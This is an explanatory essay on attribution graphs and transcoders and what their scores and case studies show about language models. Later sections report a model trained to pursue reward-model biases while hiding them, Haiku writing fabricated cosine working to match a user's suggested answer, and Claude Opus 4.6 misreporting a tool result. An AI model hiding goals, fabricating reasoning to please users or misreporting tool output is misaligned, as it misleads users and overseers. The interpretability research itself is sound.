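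On the capital-city prompt, the cross-layer transcoder probably scored higher mainly because its paths had fewer steps at which errors could enter, and not because it explained much more of each step. Per-layer transcoders had almost the same completeness (0.78, against 0.80) but a much lower replacement score (0.37, against 0.61). In a simple chain where completeness compounds at each step, 0.80 falls to 0.61 after about 2.2 steps and 0.78 falls to 0.37 after 4, which is close to the prompt's average path lengths of 2.3 and 3.7 steps. If the original model takes the longer route, the higher score reflects a shortcut in the replacement.

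The pruned graphs that researchers read also explain less than the full ones, since Ameisen and colleagues count pruned nodes as errors when scoring them. For the acronym prompt, the default cutoff reduced the graph from 236 nodes to 55 and its completeness from 0.87 to 0.70. A stricter cutoff left 27 nodes and a completeness of 0.58.

Diagrams made of supernodes leave out still more. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to score theirs because the diagrams omit necessary but dull parts, such as features that recognize a maths problem. Neuronpedia scores the groupings its users make. According to *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, Neuronpedia calls these scores "replacement" and "completeness", as it does for full graphs, but counts only the features that someone has put in a group. So a replacement score for such a diagram is not comparable with one for a full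 graph, even on the same prompt.

### Learning something from a graph

In their paper on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they present this as a rough impression that is hard to quantify. The estimate is still valuable because it is for a production model and concerns insight, which is what researchers want from the method.

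The method gave satisfying insight into an estimated quarter of the prompts tried, which is better understood as a rate of partial success than as the share of Haiku's behaviour that the method explains. The researchers chose the prompts, and a random sample of what people ask Haiku might give a quite different rate. Even in the successful cases, Lindsey and colleagues write, their findings capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

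A graph with a replacement score of 0.6 or more can trace most of the influence on an output back to tokens and still miss the interesting step, for instance if that step was the model's choice of where to attend. A graph with a poor score may still contain one clear path that answers the researcher's question.

### Higher figures in 2026

Later work has produced higher scores, some of them on open models. Draye and colleagues report a replacement score of about 0.8 and a completeness score of about 0.95 for GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. Zhuo and colleagues' scores are the most useful for comparison because they are averages over 100 prompts.

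| Source | Model | Active features per token | Unexplained | Replacement score | Completeness score | Prompts scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ameisen and colleagues | 18-layer research model | 88 | 11.5% | 0.61 | 0.80 | One |
| Zhuo and colleagues | Qwen3-8B-Base | 360 | 27% | 0.62 | 0.90 | 100, filtered |
| Draye and colleagues | GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B | Under 100 (Llama) | 20–30% | about 0.8 | about 0.95 | Not specified |

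Better reconstruction can't account for the higher scores that Draye and colleagues report, because their transcoders leave about twice as much unexplained as the research model's transcoder and about as much as Qwen's.

The choice of prompts is a more likely reason. Zhuo and colleagues kept a prompt only if Qwen predicted the next token correctly, the token was rare in general text and had not yet appeared in the prompt, and Qwen gave it a probability below about 82%. Draye and colleagues do not say which prompts they averaged over, but the one graph they display, with a score of 0.77, is for the prompt 'The opposite of "large" is'. Completing that prompt is much simpler than continuing a passage with a rare new word. Qwen3-8B-Base also has 36 layers to Llama 3.2 1B's 16, which leaves more room for long paths.

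Small differences in error at each step compound into a large difference in the replacement score. In a chain of four or five steps, the score is about 0.8 if nodes take 5% of their input from errors, and about 0.62 if they take 10%.

*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) shows that the scores depend on the prompts even when the model and the dictionary stay the same. The study scored graphs for 300 conversations of two, four or six turns, using sparse autoencoders instead of transcoders. Both scores rose with conversation length, possibly because longer conversations spread the computation over more features, but the study does not establish the cause.

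The number of active features also affects the replacement score. Of the four designs Zhuo and colleagues compared, the transcoder with the JumpReLU activation that Ameisen and colleagues use had the largest reconstruction error, at 32%, but the second-highest replacement score, 0.589. They attribute the high score to its 452 active features per token, compared with 360 or fewer for the others, because each additional feature adds a path for influence that doesn't pass through the errors.

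A replacement can get a perfect score if it doesn't have to be readable. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) builds attribution graphs directly from neurons and points out that the full set of neurons has a replacement score of 1.0. The neurons produce the MLP's output exactly, so there is no error. A replacement score therefore means little without the number of active features used to reach it.

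#### Agreement of 98.7%

*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies how Qwen-3 models handle an AI agent's memory, which involves extracting facts from a conversation, deciding how to update the stored facts, and answering questions from them. The replacement ranked the same token first as the original model on 98.7% of prompts for the models with 0.6 and 14 billion parameters, and on 97.3% for those with 4 and 8 billion.

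This figure is not directly comparable with the 50%, because the tests were very different. Mao and colleagues used 50 prompts for each of the three operations, so 98.7% means 148 prompts out of 150. Each operation had a fixed template that ended partway through a structured record, so that the next token would begin the answer. For one operation, the model only had to choose among "ADD", "UPDATE", "DELETE" and "NONE". Even a crude replacement might agree with the original model most of the time on a task this constrained, and they did not test one for comparison.

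Mao and colleagues also don't specify whether the replacement model in their agreement test included error terms. The one they describe when explaining how they build circuits does include them, which would make it match the original model by construction. Their transcoders, one for each layer, came from Hanna and Ameisen (2026), *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*.

There is some reason to suspect that they did not. Besides the top token, they compared the full probabilities using KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The average for the smallest model was 0.0004, which in a choice between two tokens is about the effect of moving one from 80% to 79%. It would be remarkable for a model to come this close after losing all its MLP layers, but small numerical differences could produce a gap of this size between models that should match exactly.

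In the smallest model, Mao and colleagues found no sign of circuits for extracting facts or for answering from them. They cite the 98.7% agreement to rule out poor transcoders as the reason. If the test included the error terms, the agreement is not evidence about the transcoders. If it left them out, the result is impressive for these three tasks, but it can't replace the 50% figure because it doesn't measure agreement on ordinary text.

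### What a "fraction explained" can mean

None of these measures is a fraction of a model's total computation, so a replacement score of 0.6 doesn't mean that researchers understand 60% of it. The replacement score divides up influence on one output, within a linear model made for one prompt. A graph can leave out the causes of attention, or contain features that nobody can interpret, without getting a lower score.

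Features whose effects cancel can also inflate the score, because influence is calculated from absolute values. Suppose one feature adds 3 to an output, another subtracts 3, and an error adds 1, and the features get all their input from tokens. The features account for 6 of the 7 units of absolute contribution, so the replacement score is 6/7, or about 0.86. But the features cancel, so the output's net input comes entirely from the error. This is an extreme case, but it shows that a graph can have a high score and still not explain what decided the answer.

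The measures are more reliable for comparisons. When researchers test two dictionaries with about the same number of active features on the same model and prompts, the one with the higher replacement score leaves less of the influence to errors. Ameisen and colleagues use the scores to track improvements in training and to find prompts on which the method does badly, rather than as goals. Draye and colleagues tried to train a transcoder directly for a high replacement score and found the results unstable and noisy.

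How well the first premise holds up depends on what the replacement is for. A researcher who wants to know how a model completed one sentence can check that sentence's graph to see whether the important steps run through features or errors. Partial coverage is often enough for this, though Lindsey and colleagues estimate that it led to satisfying insight only about one time in four. The replacement is not good enough to run in place of the original model. It disagreed with the research model on half of the test prompts, and the reconstruction error is almost twice as large for Haiku.

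The evidence is weakest for ruling a behaviour out. All the averages give most weight to common kinds of text, so if the method failed completely on one prompt in 10,000, the average replacement score would fall by at most 0.0001, too little to notice. To rule out a rare behaviour, researchers would need to know what the errors contain, but a score measures only how much influence the errors have.

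## Error nodes and whether larger dictionaries remove them

The source of the errors determines how far researchers can strengthen the first premise. If the errors come mostly from rare concepts that have no feature in the dictionary, larger dictionaries should shrink them, leaving the engineering problem that Olah described in 2023. If they come from structure that sparse features can't express, adding features will help much less.

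### A constant with no inputs

An error node holds one vector for one layer and one token position. Researchers can calculate the vector's effect on every later node, such as the 0.8 that an error node contributed to feature T in the earlier example, but they can't calculate its causes. The missing part of the MLP's output came from its neurons, so tracing an error back would mean analyzing the nonlinear, polysemantic units that researchers wanted to avoid.

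The error vector has no label either. Researchers label a feature by comparing the texts that activate it, but each error vector is specific to one prompt and may combine the effects of many missing features.

The local replacement model also holds the error constant when researchers change something earlier in the computation, even though the true error would change. Suppose an MLP outputs 2.0 and the transcoder predicts 1.5, so the stored error is 0.5. A researcher then switches off an earlier feature, and the MLP's output falls to 1.2 while the transcoder's prediction falls to 1.0. The true error is now 0.2, but the local replacement model still adds 0.5 and outputs 1.5 instead of 1.2.

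In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, Li (2026) switched off single features in a 70-million-parameter model and compared two ways of predicting how the next layer's features would respond. The median error was 74% of the true change for the standard method, which assumes that the same features stay active, and 12% for Li's method, which recalculates which features are active.

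Li then inserted each set of predicted features into the model, kept the old reconstruction error, and used the result to predict how the model's preference between two verb forms would change. The more accurate features gave worse predictions, with an average error of 0.285, compared with 0.146 for the standard method and 0.237 for predicting no change. In the real model, the reconstruction error also changes, which offsets part of the change in the features. Keeping the old error left out this offset. Li tested one task in one small model, with autoencoders that cap the number of active features, so one feature often becomes active when another becomes inactive. Anthropic's transcoders use thresholds instead, and the size of the effect could be quite different there.

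### Why include error nodes

Without error nodes, the edges into a feature would not add up to its actual input, and a graph would look complete even when it wasn't. With them, researchers can see on each prompt where the explanation is incomplete and how much influence enters at that point. Error nodes don't reveal bad feature labels, however, and Ameisen and colleagues warn that human labels are usually much too coarse to describe when a feature is active.

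The errors can also contain information the model needs. *What is the functional role of SAE errors*, a write-up of an AI Safety Camp project, examines how Gemma 2 2B picks a verb after phrases such as "The girls that the assistants hate", where the verb must agree with "girls". The researchers used a circuit built from sparse autoencoder features and error nodes. They scored it on a scale where 1 is the full model's performance and 0 is the performance with every node set to its average value.

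When the researchers averaged out the residual-stream errors at the last word, in all but the final two layers, the score was 0.13. Restoring the original values of about 25 features in layers 18 and 19 raised it to between 0.75 and 0.85, so the model apparently used something in the earlier errors to compute those later features. The researchers suspect that the errors hold half-finished features, which the model builds over several layers and no single layer's autoencoder detects. They acknowledge that the errors might instead contain ordinary features that the autoencoders missed.

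A commenter on the write-up suggested a more mundane explanation, that removing the errors gives later layers inputs unlike any in their training. This probably isn't the full explanation, because swapping in errors from a prompt with the other kind of subject pushed the model toward the other verb form. Removing errors in the MLP and attention outputs did much less damage than removing errors in the residual stream. The error nodes in Anthropic's graphs represent MLP errors, so the drop to 0.13 is probably a poor guide to how much those graphs depend on their error nodes.

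If the errors contain information the model needs, the local replacement model gets the right answer partly because researchers have added the part they can't explain. A causal chain also stops at an error node. Ameisen and colleagues describe a problem they call chain-breaking, which can occur when a model passes the same information through a series of similar features. If the dictionary lacks one of these features, the chain ends there, even if the dictionary contains all the earlier ones. A cross-layer transcoder reduces this risk because one feature can replace the whole series.

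Researchers might trace an attribution graph back through an error node by working out what feeds into the error. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to predict an autoencoder's errors from the reconstructed outputs of earlier parts of the model, but could account for at most about 10% of the total error.

### A refusal that researchers couldn't trace

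In one example from Ameisen and colleagues, a user scrambles the spelling and capitalization of a request for malicious software, and the model refuses. The graph contains refusal-related features at the start of the model's reply, but nearly all the nodes on the garbled words are error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had activated those features.

They point out that this may not be surprising, since the prompt is so unlike typical text that the transcoder is likely to predict the model's activity poorly. But the model still processed the prompt well enough to refuse. Its processing of the scrambled words affected its answer, and the dictionary captured almost none of it. People who try to get around a model's safety training often write strange prompts, so the method may be weakest on inputs that safety researchers particularly want to understand.

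The example doesn't show why the dictionary failed. The dictionary may have lacked features for scrambled words, which a larger one trained on more such text could learn. Or the model may piece the words together in a way that sparse features describe badly.

### What the errors contain

Ameisen and colleagues attribute the missing part, which they call "dark matter", partly to dictionaries that are too small to have a feature for every concept the model might have learned. Most of the evidence on this comes from sparse autoencoders and applies only partly to transcoders. A transcoder isn't given the output it has to predict, so even with the right output directions, it can fail if its features can't compute when they should be active.

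#### The early studies

In 2024, Wes Gurnee found that replacing a model's activations with an autoencoder's reconstruction hurt its predictions more than random changes of the same size. This suggested that the errors were systematic and damaging. Engels and colleagues report that in two follow-up studies, the gap disappeared when the random change pointed along the difference between two real activations. A random direction mostly misses anything the model uses, so the original comparison had made the errors look worse than they were. The follow-up results are what we would expect if the errors contain ordinary content from the model.

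Engels and colleagues then asked how much of the error a linear formula could predict from the original activation. If a dictionary lacks a feature, the missing part is a fixed direction multiplied by the feature's strength, which a linear formula can often estimate. It can't do the same for any part of the error that depends on the activation in a more complicated way. They tested public autoencoders for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 on about 247,000 activations. The formula explained between 15% and 72% of the variation in the error, depending on the autoencoder, and typically about half.

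The predictable part of the error was smaller in larger dictionaries, as expected if they were learning missing features. The unpredictable part, which Engels and colleagues call nonlinear error, stayed roughly constant in the middle layers as dictionaries grew, so long as the number of active features stayed the same. It fell somewhat in some other layers. Using a better algorithm to choose the active features reduced the total error by 3 to 5% but barely changed the nonlinear part.

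This is good evidence that there is more than one kind of error, but it doesn't show that sparse features can't capture half of it. Engels and colleagues trained a new autoencoder on each part of the error. The autoencoder for nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear one, and its features were only about five percentage points less interpretable. If nonlinear error were fundamentally different, the gap should be larger. The linear part also isn't necessarily made of missing sparse features. It could include information that is active on nearly every token, which a sparse dictionary represents inefficiently.

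The published version of *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* proposes a further type of error, called introduced error, which comes from the autoencoder itself. The triangle of three features illustrates how this could happen. When features 1 and 2 are both on, the stored point is (0.5, 0.87), but the reading for each feature is only 0.5. Rebuilding the point from those readings gives (0.25, 0.43), which is half the original. The dictionary already contains every feature, so adding more wouldn't fix an error like this, even though it comes from superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), describes the same trade-off in toy models, where a nonlinear decoder suppresses interference but also shrinks the true values.

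#### Narrow dictionaries and curved shapes

*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) offers some of the best evidence that missing features account for part of the error. It compares general-purpose autoencoders for Gemma 2 9B with ones trained only on clinical text. The clinical autoencoders left smaller errors, and those errors were more purely nonlinear, meaning a linear formula could predict less of them. These autoencoders had apparently learned medical features that the general-purpose ones lacked the capacity to represent, but specialization didn't remove all the error.

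Curved structure could explain some of that remainder. Engels and colleagues cite earlier work that found circular representations in Mistral and Llama models. Suppose a model stores the time of day as a point on a circle, with every time equally likely, and a dictionary covers the circle with evenly spaced directions, using one at a time. The average squared error is 6.4% of the squared length with 7 directions, 1.7% with 14, and 0.4% with 28. The error approaches zero as directions are added, so a curved shape doesn't by itself prevent a large enough dictionary from succeeding. But the extra features only divide the same circle more finely and don't represent new concepts.

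Shapes with more dimensions are much harder to cover. Doubling the dictionary divides the error on the circle by about four, but by the same reasoning it reduces the error on a shape that varies in ten independent ways by only about 13%. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, show in a mathematical model that an autoencoder may then use most of its capacity on such shapes and learn far fewer features than it has units. Their discussion of whether this happens in real language models is only preliminary.

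Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, looked for the effect in 844 public autoencoders, covering all 68 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They estimated the shape of the activations at each layer and found that it helped predict how quickly error fell as dictionaries grew, beyond what a layer's depth could explain. In a separate test on 150 artificial shapes, the number of dimensions determined how fast the error fell, and curvature determined how much error remained with the largest dictionary they trained. The artificial test is the stronger evidence about causes because they could vary the two properties independently, but it doesn't measure how much of a real model's error comes from curved structure.

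The errors probably include missing features, but nobody has measured how much of the error those features account for in a production model. Ameisen and colleagues' explanation is right but limited, and there is little support for the stronger assumption that enough features would remove nearly all the error.

### How error falls as dictionaries grow

Researchers at OpenAI fitted a formula for autoencoder error at one layer of a GPT-4-series model. For a fixed number of active features, it has the form

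L(n) = A n^(−α) + B.

Here L is the error, n is the number of features, A sets the scale, and α sets how fast the error falls as n grows. B is a floor that the error can't go below, however large n gets. The formula fitted better with the floor than without it. According to Engels and colleagues, the OpenAI researchers speculated that the floor came from parts of the activations, such as random noise, whose structure is too dense for sparse features to capture.

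A floor is hard to detect without dictionaries of many sizes. Most of the layers that Zaher and colleagues studied had too few, and only two sizes were available at every layer. The invented figures below show why two are not enough. Both curves match the measurements in the first two rows but give very different values for larger dictionaries.

| Features | Error if there is no floor | Error if the floor is 20% |
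|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 30% | 30% |
| 64,000 | 25% | 25% |
| 1 million | 17% | 21% |
| 1 billion | 7% | 20% |

Zaher and colleagues could estimate error floors at the few layers with more dictionary sizes. The floors tended to be higher where the activations had more dimensions and more curvature, which fits their explanation, but the sample is small.

There is less evidence for cross-layer transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues trained dictionaries of several sizes for both of their models, starting at 300,000 features. Reconstruction improved with size in both, but they also trained the larger dictionaries for longer, so the number of features wasn't the only cause. The large but diminishing gains in their graph scores are compatible with either column of the table. The survey *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?* (2025) reports that larger language models need more features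 to reach the same error, which is consistent with Haiku's higher error.

Larger dictionaries may also fail on the same tokens. Engels and colleagues found that they could predict a large autoencoder's per-token error quite well by multiplying a smaller one's error by a constant. If transcoders behave similarly, a larger dictionary would reduce the average error, but a prompt like the garbled request would remain nearly as much of an outlier. Larger dictionaries also have drawbacks. Their features tend to be narrower, and Ameisen and colleagues saw slight signs that larger dictionaries predict the effects of perturbations less faithfully.

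### What it costs

Training compute depends on both the number of features and the amount of text. Ameisen and colleagues estimate 210 H100 hours for Gemma 2 2B and 3,844 for the 9B version, about 18 times as many. The larger run has 2.5 times as many features and uses three times as many tokens, which accounts for a factor of 7.5. The rest comes mainly from the larger model's extra layers and wider vectors, which increase the compute needed for each feature.

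These estimates assume that GPUs run at half their theoretical speed, and outside groups may not come close. Draye and colleagues used 136 GPU-hours for a run on Llama 3.2 1B with about a million features and 300 million tokens. If compute grows in proportion to the number of features and tokens, a run with 2 million features and a billion tokens would have taken them about 900 GPU-hours. That is more than four times the estimate for Gemma 2 2B, a larger model.

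Sums like these are within reach of a well-funded lab and small next to the cost of training a frontier model, but they grow quickly as features are added. Ameisen and colleagues increased training time almost in proportion to the number of features, so ten times as many features take nearly 100 times as much computing. In the no-floor column of the table, halving the error from 25% would take almost 200 times as many features, and so tens of thousands of times as much computing. With a floor of 20%, no amount of computing would halve it.

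Capturing rare concepts takes more training data as well as more features. Engels and colleagues note that in earlier work at Anthropic, a concept's frequency predicted whether a dictionary had a feature for it. The largest Haiku dictionary trained on about 16 billion tokens, so a concept that occurs once per billion tokens would appear only about 16 times, and adding features without adding text would not help much.

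Choosing a dictionary's training text carefully may be more practical than collecting vastly more of it. The clinical dictionaries left smaller errors because they were trained on one kind of writing, and researchers could do the same with scrambled or otherwise unusual prompts. That would help only with behaviours they already know to look for.

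## What the case studies in production models show

A dictionary that leaves a fifth of Haiku's MLP output unexplained may still contain the features that determine a particular answer. Lindsey and colleagues looked for such cases and tested hypotheses from the graphs by changing features inside Haiku itself. They gave the most weight to changes in the output, because their method of intervening guarantees some of the agreement between features.

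### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", giving it a probability of 98%. It could reach this answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital. Or it could have memorized a link between Dallas and Austin from training on similar sentences.

The attribution graph contains two routes to "Austin". In the first, Dallas features activate a group of Texas features, and features for the word "capital" activate a group that promotes the names of capitals. These two groups together promote "Austin". In the second, a direct edge runs from the Dallas features to features that promote "Austin".

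When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, Haiku's top answers became Albany (34%) and Sacramento (33%). It still gave state capitals, but not the capital of Texas. When they suppressed the features that promote capitals, it gave answers that weren't capitals.

They then tested the middle step by replacing it. A matching prompt about Oakland gave them a group of California features. On the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the Texas features and switched on the California ones, and Haiku answered "Sacramento". Lindsey and colleagues repeated the swap with four other places:

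| Features replacing Texas | Source prompt | Injection strength | Top answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Oakland | 2× | Sacramento, 97% |
| Georgia | Savannah | 2× | Atlanta, 78% |
| British Columbia | Vancouver | 8× | Victoria, 92% |
| China | Shanghai | 8× | Beijing, 66% |
| Byzantine Empire | Thessaloniki | 8× | Constantinople, 93% |

A memorized link from Dallas to Austin can't explain these results. The prompt still mentioned Dallas, yet Haiku gave the capital of whichever place's features the researchers had injected. The three places that aren't US states needed an injection four times as strong, perhaps because their features fit less naturally into the mechanism Haiku uses for this prompt.

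The swaps don't show how much each route normally contributes. Lindsey and colleagues set the Texas features to −2 times their normal value rather than to zero. If those features had been adding 3 to the input of an "Austin" feature, they would now subtract 6, which could easily outweigh the direct path from Dallas. The researchers conclude only that two-step reasoning and a shortcut coexist.

Hanna and Ameisen report in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that circuits for this kind of question look similar in Gemma 2 2B, a far smaller model, so the two-step pattern isn't unique to Haiku.

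### Planning a rhyme

Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Haiku completes the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The graph for "rabbit" leads back to the line break before the second line. There, before Haiku has written any of that line, features for the sound of "it" activate features for "rabbit" and "habit", which later promote the word itself. Lindsey and colleagues had expected Haiku to improvise, choosing a last word to fit the rhyme and meaning only when it reached the end of the line.

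The researchers changed the features at the line break and recorded how Haiku finished the line after "His hunger was like a starving":

| Change at the line break | Most likely completions |
|---|---|
| None | rabbit 81%, habit 19% |
| Suppress "rabbit" | habit 95%, rabbit 2% |
| Suppress "rabbit" and "habit", inject "green" | green 17%, gremlin green 14%, rat's green 10% |
| Suppress the "it" rhyme, inject an "ee" rhyme | chimpanzee 42%, flea 10%, monkey 9% |

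When they tried the "green" change at other tokens, it had no effect.

The 81% figure overstates how firm the plan is, because most of the line was already written. When Lindsey and colleagues had Haiku write the whole second line 500 times without intervening, 34% of the lines ended in "habit", 34% in "it" and only 22% in "rabbit". When they injected "green", 73% of the lines ended in that word. Haiku seems to represent several candidate endings at the line break and select one as it writes the line.

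The candidates also affect the words in between. The graph for the word "like" shows "rabbit" features promoting features for comparisons. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" after "His hunger was", Haiku finished the line with "a powerful habit", which has no comparison. This is stronger evidence of planning than the choice of the last word, since a model could store a rhyme early and not use it until the end.

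To see whether the result held more widely, they injected "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and Haiku ended the line with the injected word 70% of the time. One of the successes they print ends in "hare", so the count may include near-synonyms. Because the poems were sampled at random, this result is less likely than the single couplet to reflect selective reporting. It shows that Haiku can write towards a word someone else supplied, but it doesn't show that Haiku usually picks one in advance.

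The evidence on that question is mixed, because the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, Haiku may not plan, or it may plan words for which the dictionary has no feature. The graphs can't distinguish between these explanations, so the missing features discussed earlier limit what we can conclude from even one of the method's best-known successes.

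### Adding 36 and 59

For the prompt "calc: 36+59=", the graph shows one path for the answer's last digit and others for its rough size. In the last-digit path, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for that pair, which promotes sums ending in 5. In the other paths, features for numbers near 36 and 59 activate a feature for sums near 92. Both kinds of path are needed to determine the answer. If the rough size narrows it to ten consecutive numbers, such as 88 to 97, only 95 ends in 5.

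The feature for the pair exists because the model can't do the addition in a single step. A feature adds up its inputs and compares the total with a threshold. Suppose one feature had to respond to exactly the pairs of numbers that make 5. Its combined input for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 equals its combined input for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, because both use the same four numbers. If 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 each exceed the threshold, then 1 + 3 or 2 + 4 must exceed it too, although neither makes 5. The model therefore needs an intermediate step that recognizes particular combinations. Ordinary neurons that add and threshold their inputs have the same limitation, so this step is probably not just a product of the dictionary.

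The researchers tested the split by setting groups of features to the negative of their normal values:

- Suppressing the feature for a number ending in 6 weakened the whole last-digit path but left the size paths mostly intact. Haiku answered 98, which has the right first digit and the last digit of 9 + 9.
- Suppressing the feature for a number ending in 9 gave 91, although 6 + 6 would suggest 92. The neat explanation of 98 may therefore be partly luck.
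- Suppressing the features for rough size weakened the size paths and left the last-digit path alone.
- Suppressing the feature for the pair spread Haiku's answers over a range of about five numbers, as we would expect if it had only the rough size to go on.

When asked how it had got 95, Haiku described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. But the graph for its answer in that conversation had the same parallel paths as before, so a researcher who relied on the explanation would have been wrong about the mechanism.

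The pair feature also activates outside arithmetic problems. Lindsey and colleagues read texts that activate it and found two examples. One was a table of astronomical observations in which the next entry depended on adding about 39 minutes to a start at minute 6. The other was a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where adding 36 to 1959 gives the year, 1995. Replacing the feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9 changed the predicted year to 1998. The citation is a demanding test of the feature's label because it contains no explicit sum.

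### A model trained to have a hidden goal

The most safety-relevant study concerns a purpose-built variant of Haiku, not the production model. Marks and colleagues (2025) had trained a model to get high scores from reward models, the systems that rate a language model's answers during training. Its training text described biases that reward models supposedly have, such as rating recipes higher when they include chocolate. Further training rewarded the model for acting on some of these biases and penalized it for mentioning them. The model then began to act on other biases that the training had not rewarded.

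Lindsey and colleagues trained a new dictionary of 10 million features for this model and found one that responds to descriptions of the biases. The feature was active on all 100 short chat messages they tried, whatever the subject, but on only one of them without the chat format. Training had apparently linked the idea of the biases to the assistant role.

They then suppressed this feature and several related ones, and measured the effect on three biased behaviours.

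In one case study, a model often followed a requested poem with a rhyme about the task of writing it, though nobody had directly trained it to do so. Suppressing the features associated with this habit cut the probability of the extra rhyme from about 48% to about 12%.

Another appeared when someone asked for top law schools. In 50 samples, the model followed its list with a reminder to call the emergency services 42% of the time and with encouragement to vote 56% of the time. Suppression reduced these rates to 6% and 0%.

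In the third result, the model answered "Chocolate" when asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup. Training had directly rewarded this bias, but the bias features contributed only weakly to the answer. Stronger paths ran through ordinary cooking features, such as those for herbs, which promoted "chocolate" directly. Training seems to have created a fixed habit alongside the general goal. Even so, suppressing the bias features changed the answer to "vegetables". An intervention can therefore change an output even when the features it targets contribute little to it. Someone who ran only the intervention might have attributed the answer mainly to the hidden goal.

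The researchers also knew what the training had involved, so they could recognize a feature for reward-model biases. Someone auditing an ordinary model wouldn't have that advantage.

### What a biased sample can support

Lindsey and colleagues describe their examples as existence proofs and as "undoubtedly a biased sample", shaped by the limits of their tools. They published cases where they had found something interesting in a graph, so the collection would look much the same whether readable mechanisms made up most of Haiku's computation or a small part of it. We therefore can't use it to estimate how often Haiku reasons in two steps, or what share of its behaviour the method could explain. The examples also don't show that the dictionary was necessary, since other researchers have traced similar state-capital and addition prompts with ordinary neurons.

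Selection is less of a problem for the interventions. The researchers report that they tried to run the interventions only after choosing a case, so a convincing graph could still have failed the test. They may not always have kept to this order, but the successes are unlikely to come merely from picking prompts on which the interventions worked.

The researchers answer complaints about selection by arguing that a method is best judged by its discoveries, just as a microscope's usefulness depends on what scientists discover with it. This is a fair defence of the tool, since a microscope that gives a clear image of one specimen in four is worth having, provided that what it shows is really there. The rhyme study produced such a discovery, because the graph led them to give up the explanation they had expected. When the method worked, they could spot the key mechanism within ten minutes and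 usually understood the overall picture in an hour or two. They admit that their sense of having learned things they wouldn't have guessed is subjective, since they didn't register predictions in advance or run a blind comparison.

However, the method's usefulness is not enough to show that superposition is no longer the binding constraint. That claim also depends on why the other three cases remain unclear, and the successful cases provide little evidence about that.

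Another study shows that the method was far from a reliable audit. The researchers gave Haiku a problem that involved multiplying the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and told it that the user had worked out an answer of 4. Haiku can't calculate that cosine, but it wrote out working in which the cosine came to 0.8, the value it needed to reach 4. The graph showed that the 0.8 came from the user's answer and the 5. When the researchers suggested a different answer, Haiku changed its working to match.

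The researchers had a clear guess about this case beforehand, and the graph couldn't show why Haiku attended to the user's answer at all. They write that if they looked for a problem in a model with their methods and found none, this would be only very modest evidence that the model was safe.

### Planning and memory in open models

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen tested for planning more systematically. They count a model as planning only if it represents a future word and that representation both causes the word to appear and shapes the words leading up to it. They used per-layer transcoders to trace Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Ameisen had also worked on the Haiku studies, so this wasn't a fully independent check.

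One task was to choose between "a" and "an". After "Someone who handles financial records is", the right choice is "an", because the next word should be "accountant". The largest model got more than 80% of the "an" cases right, while the two smallest always chose "a". The graphs contained features for "accountant" that promoted "an", mostly through intermediate features.

Hanna and Ameisen switched off the planned-word features where a model had answered correctly, and multiplied them by five where it had failed. On the "an" examples, switching the features off hurt performance, and multiplying them improved it drastically. Multiplying random features didn't help. Neither change made much difference where "a" was correct, probably because the models choose "a" by default. Hanna and Ameisen chose the planning features by a fixed rule and tested them over whole sets of examples, so cherry-picking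 is much less of a concern here than in the Haiku studies.

On rhyming couplets, the Qwen models gave a different result from Haiku. The largest Qwen model rhymed about 60% of the time on a set of 985 opening lines. Near the end of the second line, it attended back to the end of the first and brought forward features for the rhyming sound. When the researchers replaced those features with ones for another sound, the larger models produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, so the features help choose the ending. But the lines written with the replaced features led to the new rhyme no better than the original lines did, so the models seemed to store a rhyme without building the line around it.

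In a few couplets, Hanna and Ameisen did find features involved in planning a short phrase, such as a "night" feature that was active before "in the night". Their rule for finding rhyme features also missed many of them, which may have weakened the test. Still, the couplet results suggest that good rhymes aren't proof of planning, and that circuit tracing can produce a negative result. They don't contradict the findings on Haiku, which is probably more capable than any of the models tested.

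Mao and colleagues used circuits to diagnose failures in agent memory. A fluent wrong answer can come from a failure to extract, update or read a fact. In one example, the smallest Qwen-3 model overwrote a fact about a user's car with an unrelated preference for hiking. They built a diagnostic from the features that tended to appear in each operation's circuits, and it identified the faulty operation 76.2% of the time.

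A language model that read the record of each operation, without access to the agent's internals, scored 73.1%, and a classifier trained on the agent's internal activations scored 67.4%. The circuits seem to contain useful information, but their advantage of 3.1 percentage points over the language model is small for a method that needs a transcoder for every layer. Mao and colleagues also found that amplifying the features for extracting or reading facts did not reliably repair the agent, so they used the circuits only for diagnosis.

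### Attribution graphs in a system card

Published evidence is much thinner for production models newer than Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024. A well-documented example comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests. In these tests, Opus 4.6 sometimes misreported what a software tool had returned. In one case, the tool gave a wrong answer to a maths problem, 492, and the model claimed that it had returned the correct answer, 491. Researchers initially found features related to deception, so they investigated whether the model meant to mislead.

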